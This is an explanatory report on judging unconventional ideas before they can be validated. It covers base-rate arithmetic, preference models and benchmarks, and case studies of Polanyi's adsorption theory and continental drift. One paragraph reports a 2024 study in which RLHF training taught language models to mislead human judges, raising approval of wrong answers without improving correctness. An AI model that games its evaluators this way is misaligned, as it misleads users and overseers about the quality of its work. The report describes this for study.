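# Judging new ideas before they can be checked: how to tell a real breakthrough from an error

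## What it means to judge an idea before it can be checked

Editors, funders and companies often have to judge an idea before anyone can tell whether it is true. A journal editor decides whether to print a surprising result before other laboratories have tried to repeat it. A funding agency chooses among experiments that nobody has run. A company training an AI system rewards some of the system's answers over others, often without knowing which are right. The evidence that would settle these questions may come later or not at all.

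The hardest ideas to judge are those that depart from accepted views. Most are mistakes, but a few are correct, and some of those have changed whole fields. When the decision is made, a correct idea of this kind can look just like an error, because both conflict with what well-informed people believe. Evaluators also have many ideas to consider. *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier* (Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues, 2016) cites an estimate that executives handle, on average, more than 3,000 ideas for every commercial success. At that time, the US National Institutes of Health, which pays for much of American medical research, was funding fewer than one application in six.

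### Evaluators, validation and two kinds of error

In this report, an *evaluator* is any person, panel, test or model that scores an idea or an answer. *Validation* is the later check that settles whether the idea was right. It can be an experiment, a replication (another team repeating the work), a proof, or success in use. Validation can take seconds, as when a programmer runs a piece of code, or it can take decades.

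*Novelty* is harder to define. Boudreau and colleagues define it as departure from the established body of research. They treat it as a matter of degree, because even radical proposals tend to recombine existing knowledge in new ways. They distinguish it from what they call intellectual distance, the gap between a proposal and a particular reviewer's expertise. A routine study of kidney function may be unfamiliar to a heart specialist without being new to medicine.

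An evaluator can approve a wrong idea, which is a *false positive*, or reject a correct one, which is a *false negative*. False positives are easier to discover, because other people try to build on a published error and some of them may eventually notice it. A correct idea that is rejected may never be pursued. According to Boudreau and colleagues, applicants abandon between a third and a half of rejected proposals, along with the line of research behind them. Many of those proposals presumably deserved to be dropped, but nobody can count the ones that didn't, because nobody ran the experiments.

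### Where the standard comes from

Scientific reviewers learn what good work looks like by studying good work. The historian and philosopher Thomas Kuhn built an account of science on this in *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962). His word for the shared theories, methods and standards within which a field normally works was *paradigm*. He also used it more narrowly, for the particular achievements that a field treats as models, such as Newton's *Principia*. Students absorb these models in training, and afterwards, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thomas Kuhn* explains, scientists accept or refuse a proposed solution mainly by its similarity to them. (Kuhn also listed general virtues of a theory, accuracy and simplicity among them, but held that they cannot settle a choice alone.)

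Such a standard can change. Many people in the seventeenth century thought Newton's theory of gravitation was poor in at least one respect. It said that bodies pulled on each other across empty space but gave no mechanism, whereas Descartes had offered vortices. Once physicists accepted Newton's theory, it became the model for later ones. When Coulomb proposed a law of electrical attraction that also lacked a mechanism, physicists did not hold that against it, and its similarity to Newton's equation counted in its favor.

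Kuhn thought a field makes steady progress in normal times only because its members commit firmly to a shared framework. A reviewer who relies on that framework will judge most odd manuscripts correctly.

The people who rate the output of AI systems get their standard more directly, because their employer writes much of it down. OpenAI's *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), an early account of turning a text-predicting model into an assistant, describes a team of about 40 contractors. The researchers chose them partly by how often they agreed with the researchers on a trial task, wrote their instructions, and answered their questions in a shared chat room. Even so, the contractors agreed with one another only about 73% of the time. The researchers wrote that they had fitted the model to the contractors' preferences and, through the instructions, to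 their own, and they did not claim that these were the right people to ask.

A *benchmark* is a fixed set of questions that developers use to score AI models against stored answers, called *reference answers*. The reliability of the scores therefore depends heavily on how those answers were chosen. *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025) presents a benchmark of 2,500 very difficult questions from nearly 1,000 specialists. The organizers asked for short answers that experts in the subject accept. Contributors first tested each question on several leading language models, and the organizers generally kept the ones the models got wrong. About 13,000 questions went on to human reviewers, who did not have to verify a solution in full if that would take more than five minutes. After audits and repairs, the organizers still estimated that experts disagreed with 15.4% of the public set.

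As a side effect, the filter at the start makes a question look difficult if its stored answer is wrong, because every model that answers correctly will fail to match it.

The organizers graded responses with an *LLM judge*, a large language model that scores or compares pieces of work. They instructed it to check only whether a response matched the reference answer, and not to argue for any other answer. This makes grading consistent, but a model whose answer is better than the reference gets no credit for it. An apparent error may come from the model, the grader or the benchmark. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026) uses this distinction to audit physics tests.

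### The formula behind preference models

A *preference model*, also called a reward model, learns from people's choices between outputs to predict which output they would prefer. Developers then use its scores to train the assistant itself, a procedure called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. The usual basis is a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(B) − r(A)))

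Here r is the score that the model assigns to an answer. If A and B have equal scores, the probability that a person prefers A is 50%. If A is one point ahead, it is about 73%, and at two points about 88%. Developers fit r by maximum likelihood (Lambert, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, 2025). They collect many pairs in which a person chose one answer over the other, then adjust the model so that its scores make those choices as probable as possible. Only the differences between scores matter, since adding ten points to every score changes none of the predictions. A high score therefore means that people would probably pick this answer over the alternatives, all of which may be bad. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book on the theory of deep learning, calls a reward model a proxy, "not an absolute measurement device."

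The formula reflects the truth only to the extent that the raters' choices do. Suppose that three raters in four prefer a fluent wrong answer to an awkward correct one. The best-fitting r then scores the wrong answer higher by the natural logarithm of 3, about 1.1 points, which describes the raters' preferences exactly. The example is plausible, since the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that a labeler may reward confidence even when the answer is wrong.

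More raters would make the estimate steadier without changing what it estimates. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), pooling many people's comparisons doesn't yield a neutral "human preference" either; the resulting score depends on whom the developers sampled and how they combined the answers. Pooling can also hide agreement. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) examined responses to 107 prompts, with three participants judging which were acceptable. For 85 of the prompts, two or more responses each had the approval of at least two participants. A procedure that keeps only one response per prompt discards the others that a majority accepted.

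### Approval and truth

Reviewers who have absorbed a paradigm, benchmarks with expert answers and preference models are all *consensus-calibrated evaluators*, meaning that training or design has fitted them to agree with what experts or raters already approve. Such an evaluator estimates how likely people are to approve an idea, but an editor or funder wants to know how likely the idea is to be true. The two probabilities match only where past approval was a good guide to truth for ideas of the same kind, as it was for much ordinary work. For example, a benchmark of school arithmetic should have correct reference answers, and a model that matches them has got the sums right.

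There is less reason to expect an evaluator's judgment to match the eventual result when an idea is unconventional. Approved work includes few such ideas, so evaluators have little to learn from. Rejected work is a worse guide, because when a rejection ends a line of research, a mistaken rejection continues to look correct.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, measured how much training can raise human approval of a model's answers without making them more correct. They trained small language models on the kind of automatic proxy scores that developers use, then paid people to judge the output, allowing three minutes for a question about a long passage and ten for a computer program. Training raised approval of the answers about passages by 6.0 or 9.4 percentage points, depending on the reward model, and approval of the programs by 14.3,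 while correctness barely changed. With one of the reward models, the share of wrong answers about passages that people accepted rose from 41.0% to 65.1%.

(For the passages, the yardstick of correctness was itself the judgment of three to five readers without a time limit, so "truth" there means a more careful consensus. For the programs it was a set of tests that the code either passed or failed.)

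The models were small by the standards of 2026, and the experiment concerned false positives. It does show that a developer can raise approval of a model's answers without making them more accurate. Preference training may also favor familiar ideas, which would produce false negatives.

### A thousand unconventional claims

When correct ideas are rare, most of the ideas that even a good evaluator passes can be wrong. The *base rate* is the share of correct ideas among all ideas of a given kind. Suppose 5 of 1,000 unconventional claims are correct, a base rate of 0.5%. An evaluator that passes 90% of the correct claims and only 5% of the wrong ones will pass, on average, 4.5 correct claims and about 50 wrong ones. A claim that passes therefore has about an 8% chance of being correct.

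These numbers are illustrative, and the real base rate surely differs from field to field, but the same calculation applies. The *likelihood ratio* is how many times more often a sign appears with correct ideas than with wrong ones. Here it is 18, because 90% of correct claims pass and only 5% of wrong ones do. Multiplying the starting odds of 5 to 995 by 18 gives 90 to 995, or roughly 1 to 11, so a claim that passes is still probably false, even though a likelihood ratio of 18 is strong evidence.

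The obvious response is to be stricter. The table adds three other settings of the threshold, again with invented rates.

| Share of correct and of wrong claims that pass | Correct claims passed | Correct claims rejected | Wrong claims passed | Chance that a passed claim is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 98% and 20% (lenient) | 4.9 | 0.1 | 199 | 2% |
| 90% and 5% (as above) | 4.5 | 0.5 | 50 | 8% |
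| 60% and 1% (strict) | 3.0 | 2.0 | 10 | 23% |
| 20% and 0.1% (very strict) | 1.0 | 4.0 | 1 | 50% |

At the strictest setting, half of the claims that pass are correct, but four of the five correct claims are rejected. Raising the threshold lets fewer wrong claims through but rejects more correct ones, and lowering it does the reverse. To reduce both errors at once, the evaluator needs better evidence. Where to set the threshold depends on what passing a claim commits people to. Fifty wrong claims would be a disaster in a medical handbook but might be tolerable on a list of cheap experiments.

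Overall accuracy is a poor way to compare evaluators when so few claims are correct. An evaluator that rejects all 1,000 claims is right 99.5% of the time, while the one that finds an average of 4.5 of the 5 correct claims is right 95% of the time. Ranking reviewers or AI judges by accuracy therefore favors the one that rejects everything.

The 90% figure was also optimistic. An evaluator that reacts mainly to the conflict with accepted views may pass correct and wrong unconventional claims at the same low rate. The likelihood ratio is then 1, so a claim that passes is no more likely to be right than an unconventional claim picked at random.

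This arithmetic comes from *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False* (Ioannidis, 2005), which applied it to statistical findings in medicine. Ioannidis imagined a study of 100,000 gene variants, about ten of them truly linked to schizophrenia. The study had a 60% chance of detecting a real link and a 5% chance of a false alarm. A result that just crossed the usual threshold of significance would be true about 12 times in 10,000. *Most Published Research Findings Are False* (Moonesinghe, Khoury and Janssens, 2007) cites a survey that gives this worry some support. Of 166 reported links between genes and diseases that researchers had studied at least three times, six replicated consistently. Moonesinghe and colleagues argue that replication raises the chance that a finding is true.

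Goodman and Greenland (2007) replied to Ioannidis in a paper with the same main title, *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False*. They agreed that false claims are more common than many suppose, but objected that his model severely understates how much evidence a study can provide. A version of that objection applies to the 1,000 claims. Recording only a pass or fail ignores how strong the case for a claim is, and a claim that passes by a wide margin should get a probability above 8%.

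Hindsight obscures how hard these judgments were. Once an idea has been validated, the reviewers who rejected it look stubborn, and few people remember the wrong ideas they turned down for the same reasons. The questions to ask about each case are therefore what people knew at the time, what standard the evaluator used, and what eventually settled the matter.

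## Polanyi's theory of adsorption: a rejected author defends the rejection

In 1921 Albert Einstein and the chemist Fritz Haber rejected a theory by Michael Polanyi, a Hungarian doctor who had recently turned to chemistry. The theory concerned *adsorption*, the sticking of gases to solid surfaces, and much of it later proved sound. Polanyi later became a philosopher of science, and in the 1960s he argued that science needs the kind of authority that had rejected his theory, and that scientists have to accept losing some discoveries as a result.

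### An attraction without a known cause

In work published from 1914 on, Polanyi proposed that a solid attracts nearby gas molecules with a strength that depends only on their position, even if other molecules lie in between. Close to the surface, the attraction compresses the gas, and where the gas is compressed enough, it condenses into a liquid film that can be several molecules thick.

This let Polanyi measure the attraction without knowing its cause. Let ε, the *adsorption potential*, be the work that the attraction does on a fixed quantity of gas as it moves in from far away. A gas at pressure p condenses if that work is enough to compress it to p₀, the pressure at which it would turn liquid without any help from the solid. At the outer edge of the film, therefore,

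ε = RT ln(p₀/p)

where R is the gas constant and T the absolute temperature. An experimenter measures how much gas the solid holds at one pressure, works out the volume of the film, and gets one point on a curve of ε against volume. Other pressures supply the rest. Because the attraction depends only on position, the curve should be the same at every temperature, which makes the theory testable. Suppose a solid holds a certain volume of nitrogen at −196 °C when the pressure is 10% of p₀. At −183 °C it should hold the same volume at about 14% of the new, higher p₀.

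Polanyi could not say what the attraction was, however, and he had no formula for the curve, only measurements.

His rival had a formula. Irving Langmuir, a chemist at General Electric in the United States, proposed between 1916 and 1918 that gas molecules land on fixed places on the surface, stay for a while and leave again. Each place holds one molecule. If θ is the fraction of places occupied and K is a constant for a given gas, solid and temperature, then

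θ = Kp / (1 + Kp)

When Kp is 1, half the places are full, and when it is 9, 90% are. More pressure can then fill only the few that remain. Presenting Langmuir's Nobel Prize, Söderbaum (1932), in *Award ceremony speech*, compared the surface to a chessboard with one particle to a square. He recalled that chemists had generally imagined the gas thinning out gradually from the surface, as the atmosphere does above the earth, and that the idea of a single layer had at first seemed "particularly bold."

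The idea that adsorbed gas forms a single layer was newer than Polanyi's idea that it forms several. The historian Gábor Palló, in *Polányi kontra Einstein* (2010), traces Polanyi's idea to a textbook account of work from the 1890s and reports that his critics found his reasoning old-fashioned. In 1921 his theory departed from accepted views partly because those views had recently changed.

### Why it looked impossible

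By then, physicists attributed the attraction between molecules to electric charge. Many molecules are slightly positive at one end and negative at the other, and they can induce a similar imbalance in their neighbors. These forces looked too weak to compress a gas into several layers. Physicists also expected the first layer to screen the surface, leaving nothing to hold a second. Chemical bonds were stronger but had an even shorter range. *The kinetic theory of surface films*, a Royal Society paper of 1925, describes a belief that the attraction between molecules becomes negligible at a distance of about one atomic diameter.

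Palló considers these objections reasonable, and they seem reasonable. They followed from the best physics available, and Langmuir had experiments as well as an equation.

Langmuir's experiments were less decisive than they may have seemed. *Langmuir's Theory of Adsorption* (Swenson and Stadie, 2019) describes how he measured the uptake of gases on mica and glass, whose surface areas he knew. Nitrogen on mica leveled off well short of a full layer, with each molecule having roughly ten times the area chemists now assume it occupies. But he worked at extremely low pressures, where Polanyi's theory also predicts very little gas on the surface. Langmuir had formed his picture of adsorption over a decade of work with heated metal filaments, to which gases bond chemically. In his 1918 paper, he even included a case with several layers and warned that no single equation would fit every surface.

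### From the hearing to partial acceptance

Polanyi worked out the theory while serving as a medical officer in the Austro-Hungarian army during the First World War. The University of Budapest accepted it as a doctoral thesis, in 1917 by his own account, though Friedrich (2016), in *Michael Polanyi*, dates the defense to 1919. The examiner did not object to the idea of several adsorbed layers. Polanyi later said he would never have created the theory if he had known more of the physics of the time, and that not knowing the objections had kept him from dropping it early.

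In 1920 Polanyi took a post at an institute for fiber chemistry in Berlin, hoping to move to Haber's more prestigious institute in the same building. Haber asked him to present his theory there in 1921 and invited Einstein. Both men rejected the thick film and told Polanyi that he had disregarded what science had established about the structure of matter. He later said, "Professionally, I survived the occasion only by the skin of my teeth."

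Accounts conflict about how the rest of the audience reacted. Friedrich writes that the adsorption experts present all opposed Polanyi. Palló cites the chemist Hermann Mark, who remembered that the specialists in Haber's institute were quite satisfied with the theory because they used the same kind of thermodynamic reasoning themselves. Neither Haber nor Einstein did research on adsorption. If Mark remembered correctly, the people who knew the measurements best were the least troubled by the theory, but the more eminent generalists prevailed.

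Haber did not hold the theory against Polanyi for long. In 1923 he brought Polanyi into the institute to run a department studying the speed of chemical reactions, because he was impressed by Polanyi's work on crystals. Polanyi kept testing adsorption there with a colleague, F. Goldmann, but the results were not clear enough to convince anyone, and new papers supported Langmuir.

The missing cause came from quantum mechanics, which did not exist in 1921. In 1930 the physicist Fritz London calculated an attraction between neutral atoms that arises because the electrons in neighboring atoms shift in step. Polanyi asked him whether molecules in between would screen this force. Together they worked out that the molecules would not, and that the force reached far enough to hold more than one layer. The critics had been right that the attraction was electrical in origin, but wrong about what electrical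 attraction could do. Those at the hearing could not have corrected this mistake, but they could have given more weight to the experimental support Polanyi had offered as early as 1916.

Langmuir received the Nobel Prize two years after London's calculation. In his lecture he argued against the possibility of several layers and did not mention Polanyi. But other chemists took up Polanyi's theory. Emmett and Brunauer (1935), in *Application of Polanyi's Potential Theory to the van der Waals Adsorption*, applied it to nitrogen and argon on an iron catalyst. The theory fitted closely across the whole range of pressures, including the part where they expected a second layer. The points for −183 °C and −195.8 °C also fell on the same curve, which was the prediction that set the theory apart, though they tested only one catalyst.

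In *The Potential Theory of Adsorption*, published in *Science*, Polanyi (1963) presented London's calculation as victory in a fifteen-year war. Palló finds no convincing evidence that his opponents agreed. By the time Polanyi had his argument, most leading scientists had lost interest in the subject. There is also some reason to doubt his memory. He wrote that his belief in the theory had survived the hearing intact, but his former student Eugene Wigner recalled astonishing him with results that strongly favored adsorption in several layers.

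Polanyi once remarked, "My theory is absolutely right but not accepted," and called Langmuir's famous but wrong. Chemists today would agree with neither claim. They distinguish chemical adsorption, in which the gas forms strong bonds with the surface, from physical adsorption, in which weaker forces hold it. According to Swenson and Stadie, Langmuir's model is much more accurate for chemical adsorption, and Polanyi's has become "a widely accepted parallel theory." In *Physisorption of gases*, a technical report for the international chemists' union IUPAC, Thommes and colleagues (2015) treat the build-up of several layers as normal for most gases held physically on open surfaces. They add that in very narrow pores, the volume of the pores, rather than their surface area, limits how much gas is taken up. This is closer to Polanyi's picture of a space filling with liquid than to Langmuir's picture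 of a surface divided like a chessboard.

### The case for a conservative filter

Even though his own theory had been rejected, Polanyi wrote that the authority of scientific opinion is "indispensable," while calling its dangers "an unceasing menace to scientific progress." He also doubted that scientists could avoid the difficulty by claiming only that their views are probable. He argued that an opinion about probabilities is still a commitment that goes beyond the evidence.

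Polanyi (1962), in *The Republic of Science*, had set out three standards by which scientists judge a contribution:

- **Plausibility.** Journals constantly receive work from "cranks, frauds and bunglers" and would be swamped if they printed it. Removing obvious nonsense is not enough, so editors must often refuse a paper merely because its conclusions look unsound in the light of current knowledge.
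- **Scientific value.** This combines accuracy, importance for the wider body of theory, and the interest of the subject. Physics makes up in accuracy and scope for studying duller things than biology does.
- **Originality.** Its measure is how much a discovery should surprise scientists, much as patent law judges an invention by the surprise it would cause among people who know the craft.

Plausibility and originality conflict because scientists judge both by the same beliefs. When those beliefs give them little reason to expect a result, it surprises them but also seems less likely to be true. Still, a discovery can be surprising without contradicting what scientists believe. Polanyi's example of a daring discovery was Neptune, which surprised people even though astronomers had predicted it from Newton's theory. His own theory did contradict accepted beliefs, because it required an attraction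 that physicists thought impossible.

Polanyi considered the tension healthy. Scientists teach newcomers the accepted view so that they can make contact with reality themselves and find out where that view is wrong. No one person holds this view in full, but each scientist can judge their own specialty and the ones next to it, and these overlapping areas of competence form a chain from astronomy to medicine. Polanyi conceded that such a system will sometimes suppress original work of high merit, at least for a time, but wrote that "these risks have to be taken."

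Polanyi's example of the filter working well was a 1947 paper by Lord Rayleigh, a distinguished Fellow of the Royal Society. Rayleigh reported that hydrogen atoms striking a metal wire transferred up to a hundred electron volts of energy to it. If correct, the result would have been more revolutionary than the discovery of nuclear fission. The physicists Polanyi asked could find no fault in the experiment, but none of them believed the result or thought the experiment worth repeating, and Polanyi judged that they had missed nothing.

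### How far the argument reaches

The argument does justify some filter. Most unconventional claims are wrong, as the arithmetic in the previous section assumed, and reading them takes time. A published error can also misdirect many scientists, because they build on one another's work. Polanyi compared them to people assembling a giant jigsaw puzzle in sight of one another, each watching for the next piece that the others' progress makes possible.

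Polanyi's argument is much weaker as a defense of any particular rejection rate. Editors who reject half of their submissions and editors who reject 99% can both say that they would otherwise be swamped. To choose between these policies, an editor would need to know how many correct ideas each one loses, and Polanyi offered no estimate. His own case could not provide one, because he had persisted until the missing explanation was found.

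His two examples also don't support what he says about journals. The Royal Society printed Rayleigh's paper, and German journals had printed Polanyi's theory before he met Haber. In both cases scientists read a published claim and declined to believe it. The examples are a good argument for disbelief, but scientists can disbelieve a claim and still print it, or even test it. Polanyi himself called Rayleigh's experiments simple, so repeating them would presumably have taken little effort compared with the value of a positive result.

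Polanyi described a single scientific opinion that governs university posts, journals, grants, textbooks and school lessons. He argued for uniform standards because if one branch of science accepted weaker work than another, too much effort would go into that branch. That is a reason to hold chemistry and biology to comparable standards, but not a reason for a grant committee to require ideas to be as plausible as those in a school textbook, whose readers cannot check what they are told. He also thought that only a united scientific opinion could win public support and protect research from government planning, which he strongly opposed. But scientists can publicly agree on settled matters while funding work on competing theories of adsorption.

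A shared opinion also makes a mistaken rejection harder to overturn. Suppose a journal publishes 60% of correct unconventional ideas and 1% of wrong ones. If a second journal has the same rates but judges independently, an author who tries both has an 84% chance of publishing a correct idea, though about 2% of wrong ideas also get published. If both journals follow the same opinion, the chance for a correct idea stays at 60%, and the author may also lack the post or grant needed to collect better evidence.

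Polanyi had benefited from disagreement among the scientists who judged his theory. He received a doctorate in Budapest for the theory, which was later rejected in Berlin. Haber was among those who rejected it, but he gave Polanyi a laboratory where he could keep testing it. Paul Craig Roberts, who knew Polanyi from the early 1960s, recalled Polanyi saying that he had not been allowed to teach the theory at the University of Manchester, where he moved in 1933. Yet by 1946 the Royal Society was asking him to referee other people's work on adsorption, and in a report that January he recommended both of the papers it had sent him.

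## Continental drift: good evidence without an accepted cause

In January 1912 the German meteorologist Alfred Wegener proposed that the continents move. As with Polanyi's theory, the evidence was better than the explanation. But Wegener also made serious mistakes, and geologists took about fifty years to accept that he was right about the movement.

### The evidence and its rivals

Wegener noticed in 1910 how well the coasts of Africa and South America fit together, but he thought it improbable that the continents had once been joined and dismissed the idea. A year later he came across a survey of fossil evidence for an old land connection between Brazil and Africa, and began to search the literature.

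Ten years later, *Die Entstehung der Kontinente und Ozeane* (Wegener, 1922) presented much more evidence than matching coastlines. Mountain belts that stopped at the coast of South Africa continued in Argentina. Wegener compared the continents to pieces of a torn newspaper whose edges fit and whose lines of print run across the tear (O'Hara, 2018, *Continental Drift*). Fossils of the fern *Glossopteris* were found on southern continents that oceans now separate. Those continents also had glacial debris from roughly 300 million years ago, as though they had lain together around the South Pole.

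Geologists usually explained the fossils by land bridges that had since sunk. Gravity measurements had shown that continents consist of lighter rock floating on denser rock, an arrangement called *isostasy*, and Wegener objected that a bridge of light rock should not sink into the denser ocean floor. The older theory that mountains are wrinkles on a cooling, shrinking Earth was failing too. The historian Naomi Oreskes explains in *Continental Drift* that geologists had found far more folding in the Alps and the Appalachians than shrinkage could produce. Physicists had also discovered that radioactive elements heat the Earth from within.

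### Greenland and the missing force

Wegener tried to show that the continents were still moving. Surveyors had worked out the longitude of northeast Greenland from observations of the moon in 1823, 1870 and 1907. Their results put Greenland 420 meters farther from Europe in 1870 than in 1823, and another 1,190 meters farther by 1907, or 9 and then 32 meters a year. The stated errors were only 124 meters for the first two surveys and 256 for the last. But those figures reflected only how closely each survey's readings agreed, so they left out any error that shifted all of a survey's readings together.

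The measurements also roughly matched what Wegener expected, though they were badly wrong. He believed that Greenland had broken away from Europe within the last 100,000 years, a date that was badly wrong too. According to O'Hara, he had inferred too recent a date from the fossil evidence and thought that debris from the last ice sheets confirmed it.

| | Wegener in 1922 | Modern figure |
|---|---|---|
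| Northeast Greenland separates from Europe | 50,000 to 100,000 years ago | about 55 million years ago |
| Speed expected from that date | 11 to 21 m a year | about 2 cm a year |
| Speed measured | 9 and 32 m a year | about 2 cm a year |
| Brazil moves away from Africa | 20 cm a year | 3 to 4 cm a year |

Greenland actually moved less than a meter between 1870 and 1907. The figure for Brazil was closer to the true value, and much of its error came from the rock dates of the time, which put the age of the dinosaurs several times too close to the present.

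Wegener wrote that the question of the driving force was still open, but he had two candidates. One was a slight push toward the equator, caused by the Earth's spin and bulge. At its strongest, it is about one two-millionth of a continent's weight. The other was the pull of the sun and moon, which he thought might drag the continents west.

Even a tiny force can move a continent if the rock underneath flows easily enough. The geophysicist Wilhelm Schweydar calculated that the push toward the equator could move continents 20 centimeters a year, but he had to assume a viscosity for the rock. Geophysicists now put the viscosity of the *mantle*, the thick layer beneath the crust, about a thousand times higher, which reduces his result to a fifth of a millimeter a year.

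### The objections of the 1920s

Harold Jeffreys, a Cambridge geophysicist, showed in his textbook *The Earth* (1924) that these forces were far too weak. He also argued that the ocean floor was too strong for continents to push through it. Wegener was vulnerable to this objection because he thought the floor had resisted the moving Americas strongly enough to crumple their front edge into the Andes.

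In November 1926 the American Association of Petroleum Geologists held a symposium on drift in New York. Rollin Chamberlin, a geologist at Chicago, listed eighteen objections to Wegener's theory. Others objected to Wegener's manner or to particular pieces of evidence. The Mountain Mystery's *100 Years of Drift* (2016) quotes Bailey Willis, who thought Wegener "an advocate rather than an impartial investigator," and the fossil-plant expert Ralph Chaney, who complained that Europeans had saved their own ancient forests by condemning America's to freezing. Chaney's objection was a good kind because geologists could check it against the fossils, but it counted more against where Wegener placed the poles than against drift.

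Opinion was less uniform than the symposium's reputation suggests. Even Chester Longwell of Yale, a lasting opponent, wrote in 1926 that the hypothesis in its general form "promises a solution of certain troublesome enigmas" (quoted in Oreskes, *Plate tectonics*, 2011). The historian Robert Newman argues in *American Intransigence* (2007) that the meeting mattered much less than the book of papers that followed in 1928.

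The British geologist Arthur Holmes accepted Jeffreys's calculations and looked for another force. In his 1929 paper *Radioactivity and Earth movements*, he repeated that the tidal force would have to be ten billion times stronger to move continents, and that a force that strong would stop the Earth's rotation in about a year. The force therefore had to come from inside the Earth. Holmes reasoned that radioactive elements in the mantle produce more heat than rock can conduct to the surface, so the mantle must circulate, as water does in a heated pan. Hot rock rises, spreads sideways and carries pieces of continent apart, then cools and sinks. Earthquake waves showed that the mantle was rigid, but Holmes thought it could be rigid under a sudden shock and still flow under a steady load, as sealing wax does.

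Geophysicists now accept convection in the mantle as part of the explanation for why continents move. Jeffreys complained that the models of convection did not specify how the rock flowed, so nobody could evaluate them. His complaint was reasonable, because Holmes had given a plausible way for continents to move but no evidence that the convection currents existed.

### Was the missing mechanism the reason?

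Oreskes (1999), in *The Rejection of Continental Drift*, argues that American geologists rejected drift because it conflicted with their idea of how to do science, whereas textbooks usually say that geologists rejected it because it had no mechanism. The Americans admired what the Chicago geologist T. C. Chamberlin, Rollin's father, had called the method of multiple working hypotheses, which meant considering several explanations at once and using observations to choose among them. Wegener announced a theory in the first chapter of his book and then collected support for it, which looked to them like bad science.

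Drift also conflicted with an assumption that American surveyors had used to predict the effects of gravity across the United States very accurately. They had assumed John Henry Pratt's version of isostasy, in which mountains stand high because their rock is less dense. Moving continents would squeeze and thicken the crust, as in George Airy's version, in which mountains stand high because they have deep roots, like icebergs. Finally, geologists interpreted the past by analogy with the present, for instance by inferring an ancient climate from the animals that lived in it. Oreskes thinks they feared losing this method if the continents had once been arranged quite differently.

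The timing gives her some support. Many geologists read Holmes's paper, and some thought he had found the cause, but American opposition did not weaken. Geologists eventually accepted drift without a settled account of the force. In 1967 and 1968, geophysicists described the motions as rigid plates turning on a sphere, a description that requires only geometry.

Her account has weaknesses. Holmes published three years after the New York meeting, so the critics there were right that nobody had an adequate force. Jeffreys was English, and his objections were about physics. The younger Chamberlin did not practice his father's method. Fano and Macchia's *Robustness and The Rejection of Wegener's Continental Drift in the Thirties* cites the philosopher Ronald Giere's view that Chamberlin was defending his father's theory of how the Earth formed. O'Hara explains the difference in opinion between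 the continents more simply, by pointing out that most of the evidence lay in the Southern Hemisphere, where few Americans had worked.

The missing mechanism explains why geologists everywhere began with doubts, but not why Americans were more hostile than Europeans, who knew the same physics. Unfamiliar evidence and loyalty to Pratt's model seem to explain that difference better than a general philosophy of science does, because the Americans soon broke their own rules. In 1932 Charles Schuchert and Willis proposed that narrow land bridges had repeatedly risen from the oceans and sunk again. The only evidence for these bridges was the fossils they were supposed to explain, yet the idea was popular enough to end the American debate for two decades.

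### One idea at two journals

In the 1950s British physicists revived the idea of drift by studying the magnetism of old rocks, which preserves the direction of the Earth's field when they formed. Then the American geologists Harry Hess and Robert Dietz proposed that new sea floor forms at mid-ocean ridges and moves outward. In August 1961 Arthur Raff and Ronald Mason published a magnetic map of the northeastern Pacific. It showed long parallel stripes of stronger and weaker magnetism, which they admitted they could not explain.

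Lawrence Morley, a geophysicist at the Geological Survey of Canada, saw that sea-floor spreading could explain the magnetic stripes on the ocean floor if the Earth's magnetic field reverses from time to time. Lava rising at a ridge would be magnetized in the direction of the field as it cooled. Lava that came up after a reversal would have the opposite magnetization, and the moving floor would carry both away from the ridge in strips.

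The idea depended on drift, spreading and reversals, all of them disputed. The stripes were a reason to believe all three at once. A reviewer who gave each a one-in-three chance and treated them as independent would have put the combination below 4%, which was too low.

In February 1963, Morley sent a short paper to *Nature*, which replied about two months later that it had no room. The *Journal of Geophysical Research* then refused it in late August. In *The Zebra Pattern*, Morley quotes the anonymous referee as calling the idea interesting, "I suppose," but "most appropriate over martinis." His earlier memoir, *Early Work Leading to the Explanation of the Banded Geomagnetic Imprinting* (1986), has "a cocktail party" instead, so the exact wording is uncertain, but the meaning is the same. On September 7, *Nature* published essentially the same idea in a paper by Frederick Vine, a Cambridge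 research student, and his supervisor Drummond Matthews.

*Nature* refused Morley's idea and printed the same idea from Vine and Matthews about five months later. This is close to an experiment on evaluators, but the two papers differed. Morley relied on the published map, and the US Navy still kept the data behind it classified, according to The Engines of Our Ingenuity, a University of Houston series. Vine and Matthews had a new survey of a ridge in the Indian Ocean, and their calculations suggested that an undersea mountain there had reversed magnetization. An editor short of space could reasonably have preferred their paper. The reason for *Nature*'s refusal is uncertain. The Government of Canada's *Seafloor Spreading (1963)* states that both journals found Morley's idea too speculative, whereas Morley mentions only the lack of room.

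Morley's paper did contain numbers. He measured about 35 kilometers across a pair of stripes and estimated that the field reverses every half million years. A pair therefore took a million years to form, which gave a speed of 3.5 centimeters a year. He warned that this was good only to an order of magnitude, but both figures were close. Geophysicists now put the average interval between reversals at about 450,000 years, and plates typically move 3 to 10 centimeters a year. (The version Morley later reprinted cites an article from April 1963, so *Nature* may have seen a slightly different text.)

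Publication did not persuade many people either. Vine told Morley in 1982 that his own paper had met a poor reception at first.

### The test that settled it

If the explanation was right, the stripes on the two sides of a ridge should mirror each other, because each matching pair began as a single strip that newer lava split down the middle. The distance from the ridge to each stripe boundary should also equal the age of the reversal multiplied by the speed of spreading. Geologists could find those ages independently by using the decay of radioactive potassium to date lava flows on land.

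If the seafloor moves away from the ridge at 4.5 centimeters a year on each side, the boundary left by a magnetic reversal 700,000 years ago should be 31.5 kilometers from the crest, and one left 2.4 million years ago should be 108 kilometers from it. If the speed is steady, the same rate has to give the correct distance for every boundary on both sides.

In 1965 Vine and the Canadian geophysicist Tuzo Wilson found roughly symmetrical stripes around a short ridge off Vancouver Island, on the map that Raff and Mason had already published. The widths matched the dated reversals only if the spreading had sped up and slowed down. The mistake was in the dates. American researchers soon identified a brief interval about 900,000 years ago when the field had pointed the same way as today, and adding it made the widths consistent with a steady speed.

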